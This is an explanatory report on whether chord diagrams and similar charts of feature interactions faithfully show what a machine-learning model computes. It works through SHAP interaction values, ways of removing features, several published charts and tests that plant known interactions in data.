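# Whether Chord Diagrams and Other Feature Charts Help People Understand a Model, and How to Test It

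## What a chord diagram of features is and what counts as understanding a model

A chord diagram is a circular chart of relations between pairs. The items sit around a ring, and ribbons cross the middle to join them, with wider ribbons showing stronger relations. *Circos* (Krzywinski, Schein and colleagues, 2009) gave geneticists a program for drawing such charts, and people have since used them to show migration between countries and relations between the input variables of machine-learning models. In machine learning, the chart serves as a summary for someone who cannot follow the model's internal arithmetic but hopes to learn from the ribbons how the model works. An experiment can settle whether people do learn this, provided it is clear what the ribbons stand for and what counts as "knowing how the model works".

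### A model with four features

A machine-learning model is a rule, fitted to past examples, that takes facts about a case, called features, and returns a number or category, called a prediction. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* describes a model that predicts apartment prices from four features: floor area, storey, whether there is a park nearby, and whether the building allows cats. For a 50 m² apartment on the second floor, near a park, in a building that bans cats, the model predicts €300,000. Its average prediction over all apartments is €310,000.

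An attribution value is a number for one feature's share of a prediction. The chapter divides the €10,000 shortfall here into +€30,000 for the park, +€10,000 for the area, zero for the storey and −€50,000 for the cat ban. The four values add up to the shortfall, as they must. The zero for the storey applies only to this apartment, and the model may well use the storey for other apartments.

In this report, such numbers are most often SHAP values. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) defines these by revealing the features to the model one at a time and crediting each feature with the resulting change in the expected prediction. Because that change depends on which features were revealed earlier, the method averages it over every possible order.

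Suppose a much simpler model, with only two features, prices every apartment at €200,000 and adds €40,000 only if the apartment is both large and near a park. Half of all apartments are large, half are near a park, and the two features are independent, so a quarter of apartments get the extra €40,000 and the average prediction is €210,000. For an apartment that is both large and near a park, the model predicts €240,000.

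- If size comes first, the expected prediction rises from €210,000 to €220,000, because a large apartment has an even chance of a park. Size gets €10,000. The park then lifts the figure to €240,000 and gets €20,000.
- If the park comes first, the credits swap.

Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a SHAP value of €15,000, and the two values add up to the €30,000 difference between this apartment and the average. Lundberg and colleagues think any decent method should produce this equal split, since neither half of an "and" condition should get more credit than the other.

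But consider a second model, which starts at €180,000 and adds €30,000 for size and €30,000 for a park, separately. Its average is also €210,000, its prediction for this apartment is also €240,000, and its two SHAP values are also €15,000 each. A bar chart of attribution values for the apartment would be identical for the two models. Take away the park, though, and the first model drops its price by €40,000 and the second by €30,000. (Neither figure is €15,000. The textbook warns that a Shapley value does not license statements about how the prediction would change if an input changed, and this is why.)

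The two models differ in how the pair of features acts together. Lundberg and colleagues concede that a single number per feature mixes the feature's own effect with its effect in combination with other features. They propose a table instead, with each feature's own effect on the diagonal and a number for each pair in the other cells. This table provides the pairwise values needed to draw a chord diagram.

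### From a table to a ring of ribbons

Here is such a table for the four apartment features, with invented strengths and the diagonal left empty.

| | Area | Storey | Park | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | – | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Storey | 2 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Park | 6 | 0 | – | 3 |
| Cats | 1 | 0 | 3 | – |

*Chords*, a documentation page for the widely used charting library D3, explains how to turn the table into a diagram. Each feature gets a segment of the ring, with a length proportional to its row total. The totals are 9, 2, 9 and 4, which sum to 24, so each unit takes 15 degrees, ignoring the small gaps between segments. Area and park therefore get 135 degrees each, cats 60 and storey 30. A ribbon connects each pair with a number above zero, and its width at each end is set by the number in the corresponding cell. The ribbon between area and park takes up 90 degrees at both ends. Storey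 and park have no ribbon because their number is zero.

The length of a feature's segment is the sum of its pair numbers, which may have nothing to do with how much the feature matters by itself. If the storey moved prices by €100,000 on its own but did not interact with any other feature, it would take up almost no space on the ring. The circle has a fixed circumference, so multiplying every cell by ten leaves the drawing unchanged, apart from any labels on its scale. A ribbon cannot have a negative width, so if one pair of features pushes the price up and another pushes it down, the designer has to drop the sign or show it another way, usually with colour.

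Chord diagrams already use colour for other purposes. In the table viewer of Circos, the program the geneticists used, every segment has its own colour and a ribbon normally takes the colour of its row. When the relation has no direction, as with an interaction between two features, it doesn't matter which of the two colours the ribbon takes. Another setting colours ribbons by the rank of their value, from red for the lowest to purple for the highest. The viewer can also hide the smaller values, or stretch the scale exponentially so that thick ribbons look thicker. Its guide advises hiding the tick marks when the scale is stretched, because the widths no longer reflect the original numbers. Segment length also varies between programs. For a feature that heads both a row and a column, Circos adds the two totals, while D3 counts only the row. If the table is asymmetric, the two programs can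 therefore draw rings of different proportions from the same data.

Other charts can show the same table. In a matrix heat map, each pair is a cell shaded by strength. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, show each feature's importance on the diagonal in a second colour and reorder the rows to put the strongest features and pairs in the top left corner. For a model of student enrolment at 777 American colleges, the reordered map highlights three features that matter both individually and together: full-time undergraduates, applications received and applications accepted. A node-link network draws features as circles and pairs as lines. In *Analyze Additive and Interaction Effects via Collaborative Trees* (2024), the size of a circle shows the feature's importance, the thickness of a line shows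 the strength of the pair, and a deep blue circle marks a feature that acts mostly alone. A Sankey diagram draws bands between columns instead of across a circle, which suits flows with a direction.

The bar chart is the oldest of these displays and, for single features, probably the easiest to read. But as the two apartment models showed, a row of importance bars can hide interactions. Inglis and colleagues point out that even a feature with low importance can interact strongly. Bars can show combinations if each combination has its own bar, as in the UpSet plot in *HyperSHAP* (2025), where a grid underneath marks which features belong to which bar. This plot can show three features acting jointly, which an ordinary chord diagram can't because each ribbon has only two ends.

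Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CHORDination*, list clutter and the difficulty of judging widths among the known drawbacks of chord diagrams. They and others have measured how well people cope with these drawbacks. The astronomers in the next example worried about whether their readers would even know what they were looking at.

### A chart that came with instructions

In *Return of the features*, D'Isanto, Cavuoti and colleagues (2018) estimated the redshift of quasars, a guide to their distance, from brightness measurements. They combined the catalogue's measurements into 4,520 candidate features and searched for the best ten. The search first trained a simple model on each candidate alone, repeated this on 100 random samples of the data, and kept the one to three candidates that most often performed best. It then looked for the best feature to add to each of those, and continued until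 each set had ten. Because a step could keep more than one candidate, the search branched into a tree. In the main experiment, on about 152,000 quasars, the tree had nine branches, each a set of ten features.

The chord diagram shows that tree. Features sit on the ring, and ribbons lead from one selected feature to the next, so a reader who starts at feature A can follow the paths until they split at C and meet again at F. D'Isanto and colleagues call it "an optimal visualization tool for the description of a complex data structure". Their appendix on how to read it explains the ribbons, the colours and the three concentric arcs outside each segment, which show the feature's share of all connections, its incoming connections and its outgoing connections. They recommend reading the chart together with a table of the branches.

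The appendix describes a ribbon's width as "related to the importance of that specific connection". Each connection is a step in a search, but a reader could easily mistake it for something the finished model does. The paper's figures show how that would mislead. The feature that starts every path scored 0.121 for importance in the random forest, the separate model that made the final predictions. The feature chosen second scored 0.424, three and a half times as much. The two orderings are otherwise close, with no feature more than two places from where the search had put it. The astronomers made no error here, since they say plainly that order of selection and importance differ, but a reader who had only the diagram could not learn this from it.

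Gangwar and Ramulu's 2018 review shows correlations among the variables of a welding process as Circos plots. It too has a separate article, *Dataset for interpreting the Circos figures used in the review*, to help readers understand them. The plots don't represent a predictive model.

So a ribbon between two features can stand for a step in a search, a correlation, or something the model does. Three of these meanings need separate names. An association is a statistical relation between two features in the data, such as large apartments tending to be near parks, and it can exist whether or not the model uses either feature. An interaction is a part of the model's output that depends on two features jointly, such as the bonus for being both large and near a park. Reliance is how much the output changes when someone changes a feature or a pair of features. The same thick ribbon between area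 and park could show any of these three.

### Understanding as something people can do

Philosophers have not agreed on what understanding is. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) avoids the dispute by using a working definition of understanding as a set of abilities a person has with regard to a system. It groups these into six clusters: recognizing what a piece of information refers to, assessing whether an output is adequate, predicting what the system will do, intervening to get a result, explaining how the system works, and designing such a system. This is useful because abilities show in behaviour, so an experimenter can test them by setting a task and marking the answers.

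Asking people whether they understand a model is a poor substitute for testing whether they do. Speith and colleagues cite work by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, who had people explain everyday objects and found that they systematically overestimated their own understanding. Asking whether a chart is pleasant or convenient is an even worse measure of understanding. In the evaluation of *FINCH* (2025), a tool for visualizing interactions, five machine-learning experts confirmed its high usability, but this result doesn't show whether they could predict the model's outputs any better afterwards.

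Four abilities matter most for a chart of features. The first and most basic is reading the chart, such as picking out the strongest pair or knowing what total a segment's length represents. Speith and colleagues note that most studies assume this ability, because they choose participants who know the format or prepare them beforehand, and that laypeople may not understand a format like a correlation matrix without labels and a description. The second is predicting the model's output, such as the price it will give a large apartment with no park nearby. The third is stating the model's rule, for example that a park adds €40,000 but only to large apartments. Someone might predict well without knowing the rule, as an estate agent might after watching the model value a thousand apartments. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar line between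 "knowing that" and "knowing how", and allows for shallow and deep degrees of both.

The fourth ability is knowing what the chart leaves open. It is close to what Speith and colleagues call assessing, but applied to the chart instead of the model. It is unusually hard with chord diagrams because they omit so much. If the model's €40,000 bonus were a €40,000 penalty, the interaction would be just as strong and the ribbon just as wide. A viewer of an unsigned interaction chart can therefore conclude only that area and park interact more strongly than the other pairs do. The chart does not support the conclusion that parks raise the price of large apartments, even if that conclusion is true.

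A chart can fail its viewers in two ways. It can lack faithfulness, meaning that its ribbons don't match anything the model computes, or readers can miss what the ribbons show or read too much into them. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), which adopts the abilities view, makes a similar distinction between understanding how information is presented and understanding its content. It also lists correctness among the things a good explanation needs.

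Understanding a model through a chart requires both links. A metallurgist who reads every ribbon of the welding plots correctly has learned about correlations among welding variables but nothing about any model. A faithful chart of interactions doesn't help a reader who mistakes segment length for importance. The model-to-chart link has to be tested first, because if the chart is unfaithful, the people who score highest on reading it will have learned the most false things about the model.

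## Finding out what the ribbons measure

A chord diagram can be faithful to a model only if its ribbon widths come from the model, and in some published charts they don't. Any measure that gives one number per pair of features can set the widths, including correlations between features, counts of how often a model's rules mention two features together, SHAP interaction values, and correlations between SHAP values.

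A small invented model shows how far apart these numbers can be. It has four features, A, B, C and D, and each is +1 or −1 with equal odds. A and B have the same value in 95% of cases. C and D are independent of each other and of everything else. The model's output is

3A + 2CD

A therefore moves the output up or down by 3. C and D together move it by 2, upwards if they match and downwards if they differ. B is not in the formula, so changing B never changes a prediction. The two features that work together in this model are C and D.

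### Correlation, which needs no model

The usual measure of association between two features X and Y is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

r = cov(X, Y) / √(var(X) × var(Y))

The covariance, cov(X, Y), is the average over all cases of (X − mean of X) × (Y − mean of Y). It is positive when the two features tend to be above their averages together. The variance, var(X), is the average of (X − mean of X)². Dividing the covariance by the square root of var(X) × var(Y) keeps the correlation, r, between −1 and +1.

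All four features have a mean of zero, so the covariance of A and B is the average of A × B. That product is +1 in 95% of cases and −1 in 5%, which averages to 0.9. Each feature is always +1 or −1, so its variance is 1 and r equals the covariance, 0.9. For every other pair, the product is +1 as often as −1, so r is zero.

A chart of correlations therefore has a single ribbon, between A and B. The formula does not use the model's output, so the ribbon would be just as wide if the model used only C or if there were no model.

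### Interaction values, and two ways to remove a feature

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, define the SHAP interaction value, which does depend on the model. Write v(S) for the output one would expect from knowing only the features in a set S. For two features i and j outside S, the joint effect is

∇(S) = v(S, i, j) − v(S, i) − v(S, j) + v(S)

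This is what i and j add together, minus what each adds alone. The interaction value is a weighted sum of these joint effects:

Φ(i, j) = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 2)! / (2 × (M − 1)!) ] × ∇(S)

M is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and an exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The sum (Σ) runs over every set S that contains neither i nor j, including the empty set. With four features, the weight in square brackets is 1/6 for the empty set, 1/12 for each of the two sets with one feature, and 1/6 for the set with both remaining features. These weights add to one half because the formula splits each interaction equally between two cells of the table, Φ(i, j) and Φ(j, i), which sum to the pair total.

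To compute v(S), the software has to fill in values for the features outside S. One way is to draw them from the whole dataset, ignoring the values of the features in S. This breaks the link between A and B.

Take the case in which all four features are +1, so that the output is 5. With the link broken, the pair C and D works out as follows:

- Knowing C alone adds nothing to the expected output, because D is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The same goes for knowing D alone.
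- Knowing both adds 2.
- The joint effect is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2, whatever is known about A and B. Half of it goes into each cell, and the pair total is 2.

Knowing A adds 3, knowing B adds nothing, and knowing both adds 3, so the joint effect of A and B is 3 − 3 − 0 + 0 = 0. The chart's only ribbon joins C and D. When a chord diagram has one ribbon, the two features it joins each take half the ring, so this chart differs from the correlation chart only in its labels.

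The other way to remove a feature is to condition on the known features, filling in the missing one with values typical of cases that share them. The model still doesn't use B, but B is now informative because it predicts A well. When B is +1, A is +1 in 95% of cases, so the expected value of A is 0.9 and the expected output is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. The expected output is 3 when A alone is known, and also when both are known. The joint effect of A and B is therefore 3 − 3 − 2.7 + 0 = −2.7, again regardless of which other features are known. C and D are each independent of every other feature, so their total stays at 2.

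This chart has two ribbons, and the wider one leads to a feature that the model never uses. A and B each take up about 103 degrees of the ring, compared with about 77 each for C and D.

B also gets a SHAP value. It gets credit for 2.7 in the half of all orders where it comes before A and 0 in the other half, which averages to 1.35. A gets 3 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, which averages to 1.65, so the two values add up to 3. C and D get only 1 each, so a bar chart of these values would rank B, which the model doesn't use, above C and D, which it does use.

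In other cases, some of the signs change, but the sizes of the interactions and of B's SHAP value stay the same. The interaction between C and D is +2 when they match and −2 when they differ. Over the dataset, both this interaction and the A–B interaction average to zero. A designer summarising many cases therefore has to average the sizes and ignore the signs.

The interaction of −2.7 is negative because A and B overlap, with A already providing most of the information B gives about the output. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, read a positive interaction as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. *InstaSHAP* (2025) also separates synergistic from redundant interactions when inputs are correlated, and warns that the two kinds of effect can be conflated. Ribbon width doesn't show whether an interaction is synergy or redundancy, and colouring the ribbons by sign would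 only partly solve this. When A and B are both −1, the same overlap produces an interaction of +2.7, because both features then push the output down.

### Correlated SHAP values without an interaction

If the model is instead 3A + 3B, then with the link between A and B broken, A's SHAP value is 3A and B's is 3B. Multiplying both features by 3 doesn't change their correlation, so the SHAP values also correlate at 0.9. When both features are +1, knowing both adds 6 and knowing either one alone adds 3, so the joint effect is 6 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 0. A chart of correlations between SHAP values would have a thick ribbon between two features that don't interact.

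This measure can also identify the right pair. In the original model, C and D interact, and their SHAP values both equal C × D, so the values correlate perfectly. But the correlation would still be perfect if the coefficient of CD were 0.002 instead of 2, so it doesn't measure how strong the interaction is. The correlation can also be low when two features interact. In the model 3C + 3D + 2CD, the interaction is as strong as before, but the SHAP values are 3C + CD and 3D + CD, and their correlation is only 0.1.

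The number of rules in which two features appear together also depends on the model but doesn't isolate interactions. A single decision tree that computes 3A + 2CD exactly has to test A, C and D on every branch, so A and C appear together as often as C and D do.

The table compares the measures on both models. The SHAP rows show average sizes over all cases.

| What sets the ribbon's width | Does it depend on the model? | A–B in 3A + 2CD | C–D in 3A + 2CD | A–B in 3A + 3B |
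|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between features | No | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Share of branches that test both, in one exact tree | Yes | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| SHAP interaction, link broken | Yes | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| SHAP interaction, conditioning | Yes, and on correlations in the data | 2.7 | 2 | 5.1 |
| Correlation between SHAP values, link broken | Yes, and on correlations in the data | undefined | 1.0 | 0.9 |

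One entry is undefined because B's SHAP value is always zero, and a correlation can't be calculated for a constant. The 5.1 comes from the same steps as before. When A and B are both +1, knowing either one gives an expected output of 3 + 2.7 = 5.7, so the joint effect is 6 − 5.7 − 5.7 + 0 = −5.4. When A and B differ, the joint effect is zero. They match in 95% of cases, so the average size of the joint effect is 0.95 × 5.4 ≈ 5.1.

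### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued for years over which way of removing a feature is right. Those who break the link between the removed feature and the others call their values "interventional" or "marginal", and those who condition on the remaining features call theirs "observational" or "conditional". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent, which real features seldom are.

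Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for breaking the link between features. They see the question as causal. A model is a mechanism with separate inputs, so you find out what an input does by setting it, even if in the world it usually moves along with another. The original justification for SHAP relied on conditioning, while its software broke the link as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right, and that later changes intended to improve SHAP by conditioning properly were a mistake. Their approach guarantees that a feature the model ignores gets a value of zero.

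Those who prefer conditioning object that breaking the link between features feeds the model cases that could never occur, such as a 20 m² apartment with five bedrooms. In the four-feature example, when A is known to be +1, half of the filled-in values of B are −1, although A and B differ in only 5% of real cases. This does no harm in a model as simple as 3A + 2CD, but a flexible model's output can be almost arbitrary on cases unlike its training data, and the ribbons would be computed partly from those outputs. *shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for conditional values, warns that ignoring dependence between features leads to misleading conclusions when that dependence is strong.

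Suppose A and B always matched. The models 3A and 3B would then make the same prediction for every real case. Breaking the link between A and B would give all the credit to A in the first model and to B in the second, while conditioning would give each feature half in both. Someone who cares only about predictions on real cases could fairly say that the two models are the same and should get the same explanation, as they do with conditioning. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which mainly uses conditioning, quotes a description of conditional values as reflecting dependence on the information a feature communicates "rather than its algebraic dependence".

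Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. To show the disagreement on real data, they used health records of 25,535 Americans to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index got no credit with the link broken, but it got some with conditioning because it correlates with features in the model, and the importance of the other features fell. Adding a column to the list of features can therefore change a conditioned chart even if the model stays the same. In the four-feature example, taking B off the list would raise A's SHAP value from 1.65 to 3 and remove the widest ribbon.

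Two further experiments by Chen and colleagues favour different methods. In the first, they trained a model to predict whether borrowers on a lending site would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. Predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the ranking from the broken-link method. This result was almost guaranteed. For a linear model, that method gives each feature a value of β × (x − μ), where β is the feature's weight in the model, x its value and μ its average, and setting the feature to its average changes the output by exactly this amount. The experiment is still the right test for an applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's decision.

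The second experiment used gene activity in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, summed their activity, added some noise, and treated the result as the response to a drug. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking them by broken-link values. This is because the lasso may keep the wrong gene from a group, and conditional values give some of that gene's credit to the true gene it is correlated with. But a biologist could also train an elastic net, which already spreads weight across correlated features, and then use broken-link values.

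A chart that is meant to explain how a model works should use the broken-link values. Chen and colleagues say as much, recommending them for most cases where the aim is to explain the model itself. Conditional values are more useful for questions about what the model's inputs stand in for. If B were a person's ethnicity, which a lender had deliberately left out, the A–B ribbon would be a warning that A may be acting as a substitute. (A plain correlation between A and B would give the same warning, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.)

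Conditional values are also harder to compute. Calculating the 2.7 required knowing that A and B match in exactly 95% of cases. With real data, someone has to estimate such relations for every combination of known features. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists this as a disadvantage of the method. Chen and colleagues found that their own sampling estimates converged more slowly as correlations rose. A ribbon in a conditioned chart can therefore be wide partly because of estimation error.

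### What the software does by default

TreeSHAP, the algorithm that Lundberg and colleagues wrote for models built from decision trees, doesn't fit neatly into either category. Their definition conditions on the known features, but the algorithm uses a shortcut. At each split, it follows the matching branch if the feature is known. Otherwise, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. If no branch tests B, knowing B doesn't change the result, so B gets zero.

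When a tree does test both correlated features, the shortcut gives a third answer. Suppose a tree computes 3A + 3B by testing A and then B, and A and B are both +1.

- If only A is known, the algorithm follows A's branch and weights B's branches 95 to 5. The expected output is 5.7.
- If only B is known, it weights A's branches 50 to 50, because it reaches A before it has used B. The expected output is 3.
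- If both are known, the output is 6.

The joint effect is 6 − 5.7 − 3 + 0 = −2.7, halfway between the 0 from breaking the link and the −5.4 from conditioning. The SHAP values are 4.35 for A and 1.65 for B, even though the formula treats the two features identically. If the tree tested B first, the values would swap.

TreeSHAP software now offers this "path-dependent" route and one that breaks the link. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases use the second by default. Readers therefore can't tell what a ribbon means from the statement "We used TreeSHAP" alone.

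The shapiq library, a Python package for computing interactions between features, can draw them as a network. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) uses one to explain a single prediction about a loan applicant, with the width of each line showing the size of an interaction. The amount of credit mattered strongly only in combination with other features. It pushed the output up together with the instalment rate, and down together with the length of the loan. Users of shapiq can choose whether to fill in removed features by breaking the link or by conditioning. For the model 3A + 2CD, this choice determines whether the network has a line between A and B. *Beyond TreeSHAP* cautions that the results depend strongly on how the software treats removed features, and calls for user studies to check whether showing interactions improves people's understanding.

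The shapiq library also reports the whole interaction between a pair, while the table defined by Lundberg and colleagues splits it equally between two cells. The C–D interaction would be 2 in shapiq and 1 in each of the table's two cells. This doesn't affect the relative widths within a chart, but it matters when comparing numbers between charts.

### Three published cases

Artamonov, Popova and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning with SHAP Identifies Key Biomarkers*, studied 49 blood measurements from 120 elderly people, some healthy and the others with stroke, diabetes, poor circulation in the brain or vascular dementia. They trained a tree-based model to tell the five groups apart. The first panel of one figure is a heat map of SHAP interaction values, averaged over the five groups, and the second is a circular "feature interaction network". In the network, lines join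 pairs of measurements, and thicker lines mean stronger relations.

The network is drawn from correlations in the data, so a reader who wants to know about the model needs the heat map instead. Artamonov and colleagues kept the half of the measurements that carried the most information about the diagnosis, and drew a line between any two whose correlation was above 0.3 in either direction. They explain this clearly in the text, and describe the network and the heat map as complementary. But in the caption they call the second panel the "corresponding" network, as if it showed the same values as the first, and in the discussion they refer to a "SHAP interaction network". They list haemoglobin and haematocrit, two measures of red blood cells, among the strongly correlated features. If both made it into the network, a thick line would join them even if the model used neither.

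The second case does use the model, but its diagrams show correlations instead of interactions. Zhao, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning Reveals Pattern-Specific Drivers of Depression*, used a Chinese survey of 14,981 people aged 45 and over to predict symptoms of depression. Of the fifteen kinds of model they tried, a Gaussian process classifier did best for people with at least two chronic conditions, and a generalized additive model did best for everyone else. Their circular network diagrams are meant to show "synergistic interactions". The SHAP software computes exact interaction values for tree-based models, but neither of these models is tree-based, so Zhao and colleagues set the thickness of each line by the Spearman (rank) correlation between two features' SHAP values. They call this correlation a "surrogate for interaction strength", and they hid lines where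 it was below 0.1.

As in the model 3A + 3B, such a correlation can be high without any interaction. A standard generalized additive model adds up one curve per feature to get the log-odds, a rescaled probability. Zhao and colleagues calculated their SHAP values on that scale, so every interaction in their generalized additive model is zero unless they added terms for pairs of features. Yet they report an "interaction strength" of 0.4786 between two kinds of disability (difficulty with basic self-care and difficulty with tasks such as shopping) and 0.4352 between gender and drinking.

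These numbers most likely reflect correlations among the people in the survey. For example, people who can't dress themselves often can't shop either, and men in this survey drink more than women. In an additive model, a feature's SHAP value depends on that feature alone, so for two yes-or-no features, the correlation between their SHAP values is the same size as the correlation between the features themselves, apart from sampling error. The Gaussian process classifier can contain real interactions, so its lines may mix interactions with correlations in the data, and readers can't tell the two apart from the diagram.

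For patients with digestive and joint disease, Zhao and colleagues report an interaction strength of 0.4586 between shoulder pain and knee pain, and suggest "pain-management protocols addressing shoulder–knee synergy". If that number is also a correlation between SHAP values, it may reflect only that the two pains often occur together, and it would not be evidence that the model predicts extra depression from having both.

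Ghosh, Das and Chakrabarti (2026), in *A New Technique for AI Explainability using Feature Association Map*, go further and offer a graph of associations as the basis for explaining a model. Their method, FAMeX, joins two features when their correlation is at least 0.67 and gives each feature a redundancy grade from 1 to 3. It then calculates

importance = relevance / similarity

Relevance is a feature's mutual information with the outcome, divided by the average over all features. Mutual information measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Similarity is the square of the redundancy grade, divided by the average grade. The calculation doesn't use the model's predictions, so any two models trained on the same data get the same explanation.

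FAMeX can rank an unused feature above features that interact, as the four-feature example shows. Suppose the outcome is exactly 3A + 2CD, with its four possible values treated as classes, and a model predicts it perfectly. C alone provides no information about the outcome, because D is as likely to reverse C's effect as to preserve it. The same is true of D, so both get an importance of zero. B provides 0.71 bits of information about the outcome and A provides 1 bit. A and B have the same redundancy grade, so B, the unused feature, ranks second with 71% of A's importance.

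Ghosh and colleagues tested FAMeX on eight public datasets by training new classifiers on the 30% of features that each method ranked highest and comparing their accuracy. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, averaged 80.2% accuracy with FAMeX's choices and 71.8% with SHAP's, and three other kinds of classifier also did better with FAMeX. This suggests FAMeX selects features well. It penalises redundancy, which helps because a small set of features works better without duplicates. But the test can't show which features an existing model uses, because it trains a new model each time. The SHAP rankings are also suspiciously poor, since random forests did slightly better with the 30% of features that SHAP ranked lowest (72.9%) than with the 30% it ranked highest.

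### Questions to ask of a chart

Answering a few questions in the caption would clear up most of the confusion in these cases. When the answers aren't there, they are usually in the methods section or the code.

- Would the ribbons change if someone replaced the model with a different one trained on the same data? If not, the chart describes the data.
- What formula sets the width? The word "interaction" doesn't settle this, since Artamonov and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues use it for two different kinds of correlation.
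- How did the software fill in removed features, and which features were on the list? A chart based on conditioning can have wide ribbons to features that the model never uses.
- Does a ribbon describe one case or an average over many? If it is an average, the designer should say whether positive and negative values could cancel out.
- On what scale did the designer measure the output? A model that simply adds its features on the log-odds scale will show interactions on the probability scale, because equal steps in log-odds make smaller differences to a probability near 0 or 1.
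- What is missing? Artamonov and colleagues hid correlations below 0.3 and removed any feature left without a line, however much the model used it.

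## Checking the chart against the model

A designer can check a chart against its model before any user sees it. Because the designer can run the model on any input and retrain it on any data, they can set up cases with a known right answer and see whether the ribbons match. The closest published test of a circular feature chart is from 2014.

### Planted interactions in Ciruvis

Bornelöv, Marillet and Komorowski (2014), in *Ciruvis*, presented a web tool that draws a ring from a rule-based classifier, a model made of IF-THEN rules. One such rule might be that if the gene MIF is highly active and the gene GPX1 is not, the patient has chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. Each segment of the ring is a condition, such as "MIF = high", so a feature appears once for each of its values. A ribbon joins two conditions that occur together in at least one rule, and its score is

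score(x, y) = Σ support(r) × accuracy(r)

The sum runs over every rule r that contains both conditions. Support is the number of training cases that meet all the rule's conditions, and accuracy is the share of those cases that have the predicted outcome. Their product is the number of cases the rule predicts correctly. If a pair occurs in one rule that matches 40 cases with accuracy 0.9 and another that matches 20 with accuracy 0.75, it scores 36 + 15 = 51.

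Two conditions can score highly just because each is a good predictor by itself. To find out how often a thick ribbon meant a real interaction, Bornelöv and colleagues simulated data in which they knew which features interacted. Each dataset had 1,000 cases, 15 binary features and a binary outcome. Five features correlated with the outcome individually, with strengths that rose in equal steps from zero to a maximum X. The other ten formed five pairs. Neither feature in a pair predicted the outcome alone, but the two together did, with strengths that rose across the pairs in equal steps from zero to a maximum Y. X and Y each took 21 values between 0 and 1, which made 441 settings. For each setting, the researchers generated 50 datasets, trained a classifier on each, and merged the rules from all 50 into one set for charting.

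With X at zero and Y at 0.10, the classifiers did hardly better than guessing. Even so, the two strongest ribbons in the chart belonged to the strongest planted pair, and two weaker pairs were also visible. The score is evidently sensitive, but pooling rules from 50,000 simulated cases helped. A single dataset of 1,000 would produce a noisier chart. Viewers also couldn't tell from the chart that the model was almost useless.

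A little correlation made the planted pair barely visible. When X rose to 0.15 and Y stayed at 0.10, one of the pair's ribbons had only 0.7% of the chart's total score. Bornelöv and colleagues then deleted the two features that correlated most with the outcome and retrained. The ribbon rose to 1.8%, which made it the strongest in the chart, and deleting two more correlated features raised it to 4.3%. When correlated features hide an interaction like this, they call it masking. When correlations and interactions were both strong, the planted pairs were visible, but ribbons between individually predictive features outranked them. One clue that these ribbons were spurious was that they came from conditions with many other strong ribbons, while the planted pairs joined conditions that had few.

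The learning algorithm caused much of the masking. When the strongest pair completely determined the outcome, the classifiers got 998 or 999 of 1,000 cases right when X was below 0.25. At X = 0.45, they got only 828 right, because the algorithm tended to select rules with correlated features over better rules that used the pair. A chart that leaves out an interaction is accurate if the model failed to learn it.

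Bornelöv and colleagues also tried real data, the 1990 census records of California neighbourhoods, with house value as the outcome. Median income dominated the strongest ribbons, so they removed it and retrained. Accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.5%, and the new chart described this weaker model. For the ten strongest ribbons for cheap neighbourhoods, they then tested whether each pair of conditions predicted low prices better than expected from multiplying the two separate effects. Three of the ten were significant interactions. One paired a middling population with a middling number of rooms. It was 67.8% accurate, against an expected 51.7%, probably because prices depend on the number of rooms per person.

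Three in ten may underestimate the share of ribbons that show real interactions. Three of the ten ribbons joined latitude to longitude, and only one of those passed the test, although an earlier study had found a very strong interaction between the two. The test assumes independent effects, but latitude and longitude have a correlation of −0.92 in California. Still, a viewer who assumed that the ten strongest ribbons showed ten interactions would probably have been wrong about several.

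### Planting a structure and looking for it

Any designer can repeat this exercise with their own chart. They can also separate the chart's errors from the model's, which wasn't possible with Ciruvis, by drawing the chart once from the formula that generated the data and once from a model trained on that data. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) used eight formulas, such as x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄, and scored each method by the share of its top-ranked pairs that were in the formula. Shapley interaction values scored 1.00 with the formula itself as the model and 0.94 on trained random forests and boosted trees, where the values from the tree-specific algorithm scored 0.91. For a formula with no interactions, the largest spurious value on the trained tree models was about 4 or 5% of the standard deviation of the output, so ribbons of that size should not be interpreted.

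A test of the chart should vary correlation and interaction separately. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) generates one series of datasets in which the features stay independent while the weight on interactions rises from zero to 0.75. In another series, the interactions stay fixed while the correlation between features rises from 0.30 to 0.85. A chart of interactions should change across the first series. If its ribbons widen when only the correlation rises, the chart is at least partly showing correlations in the data rather than interactions in the model.

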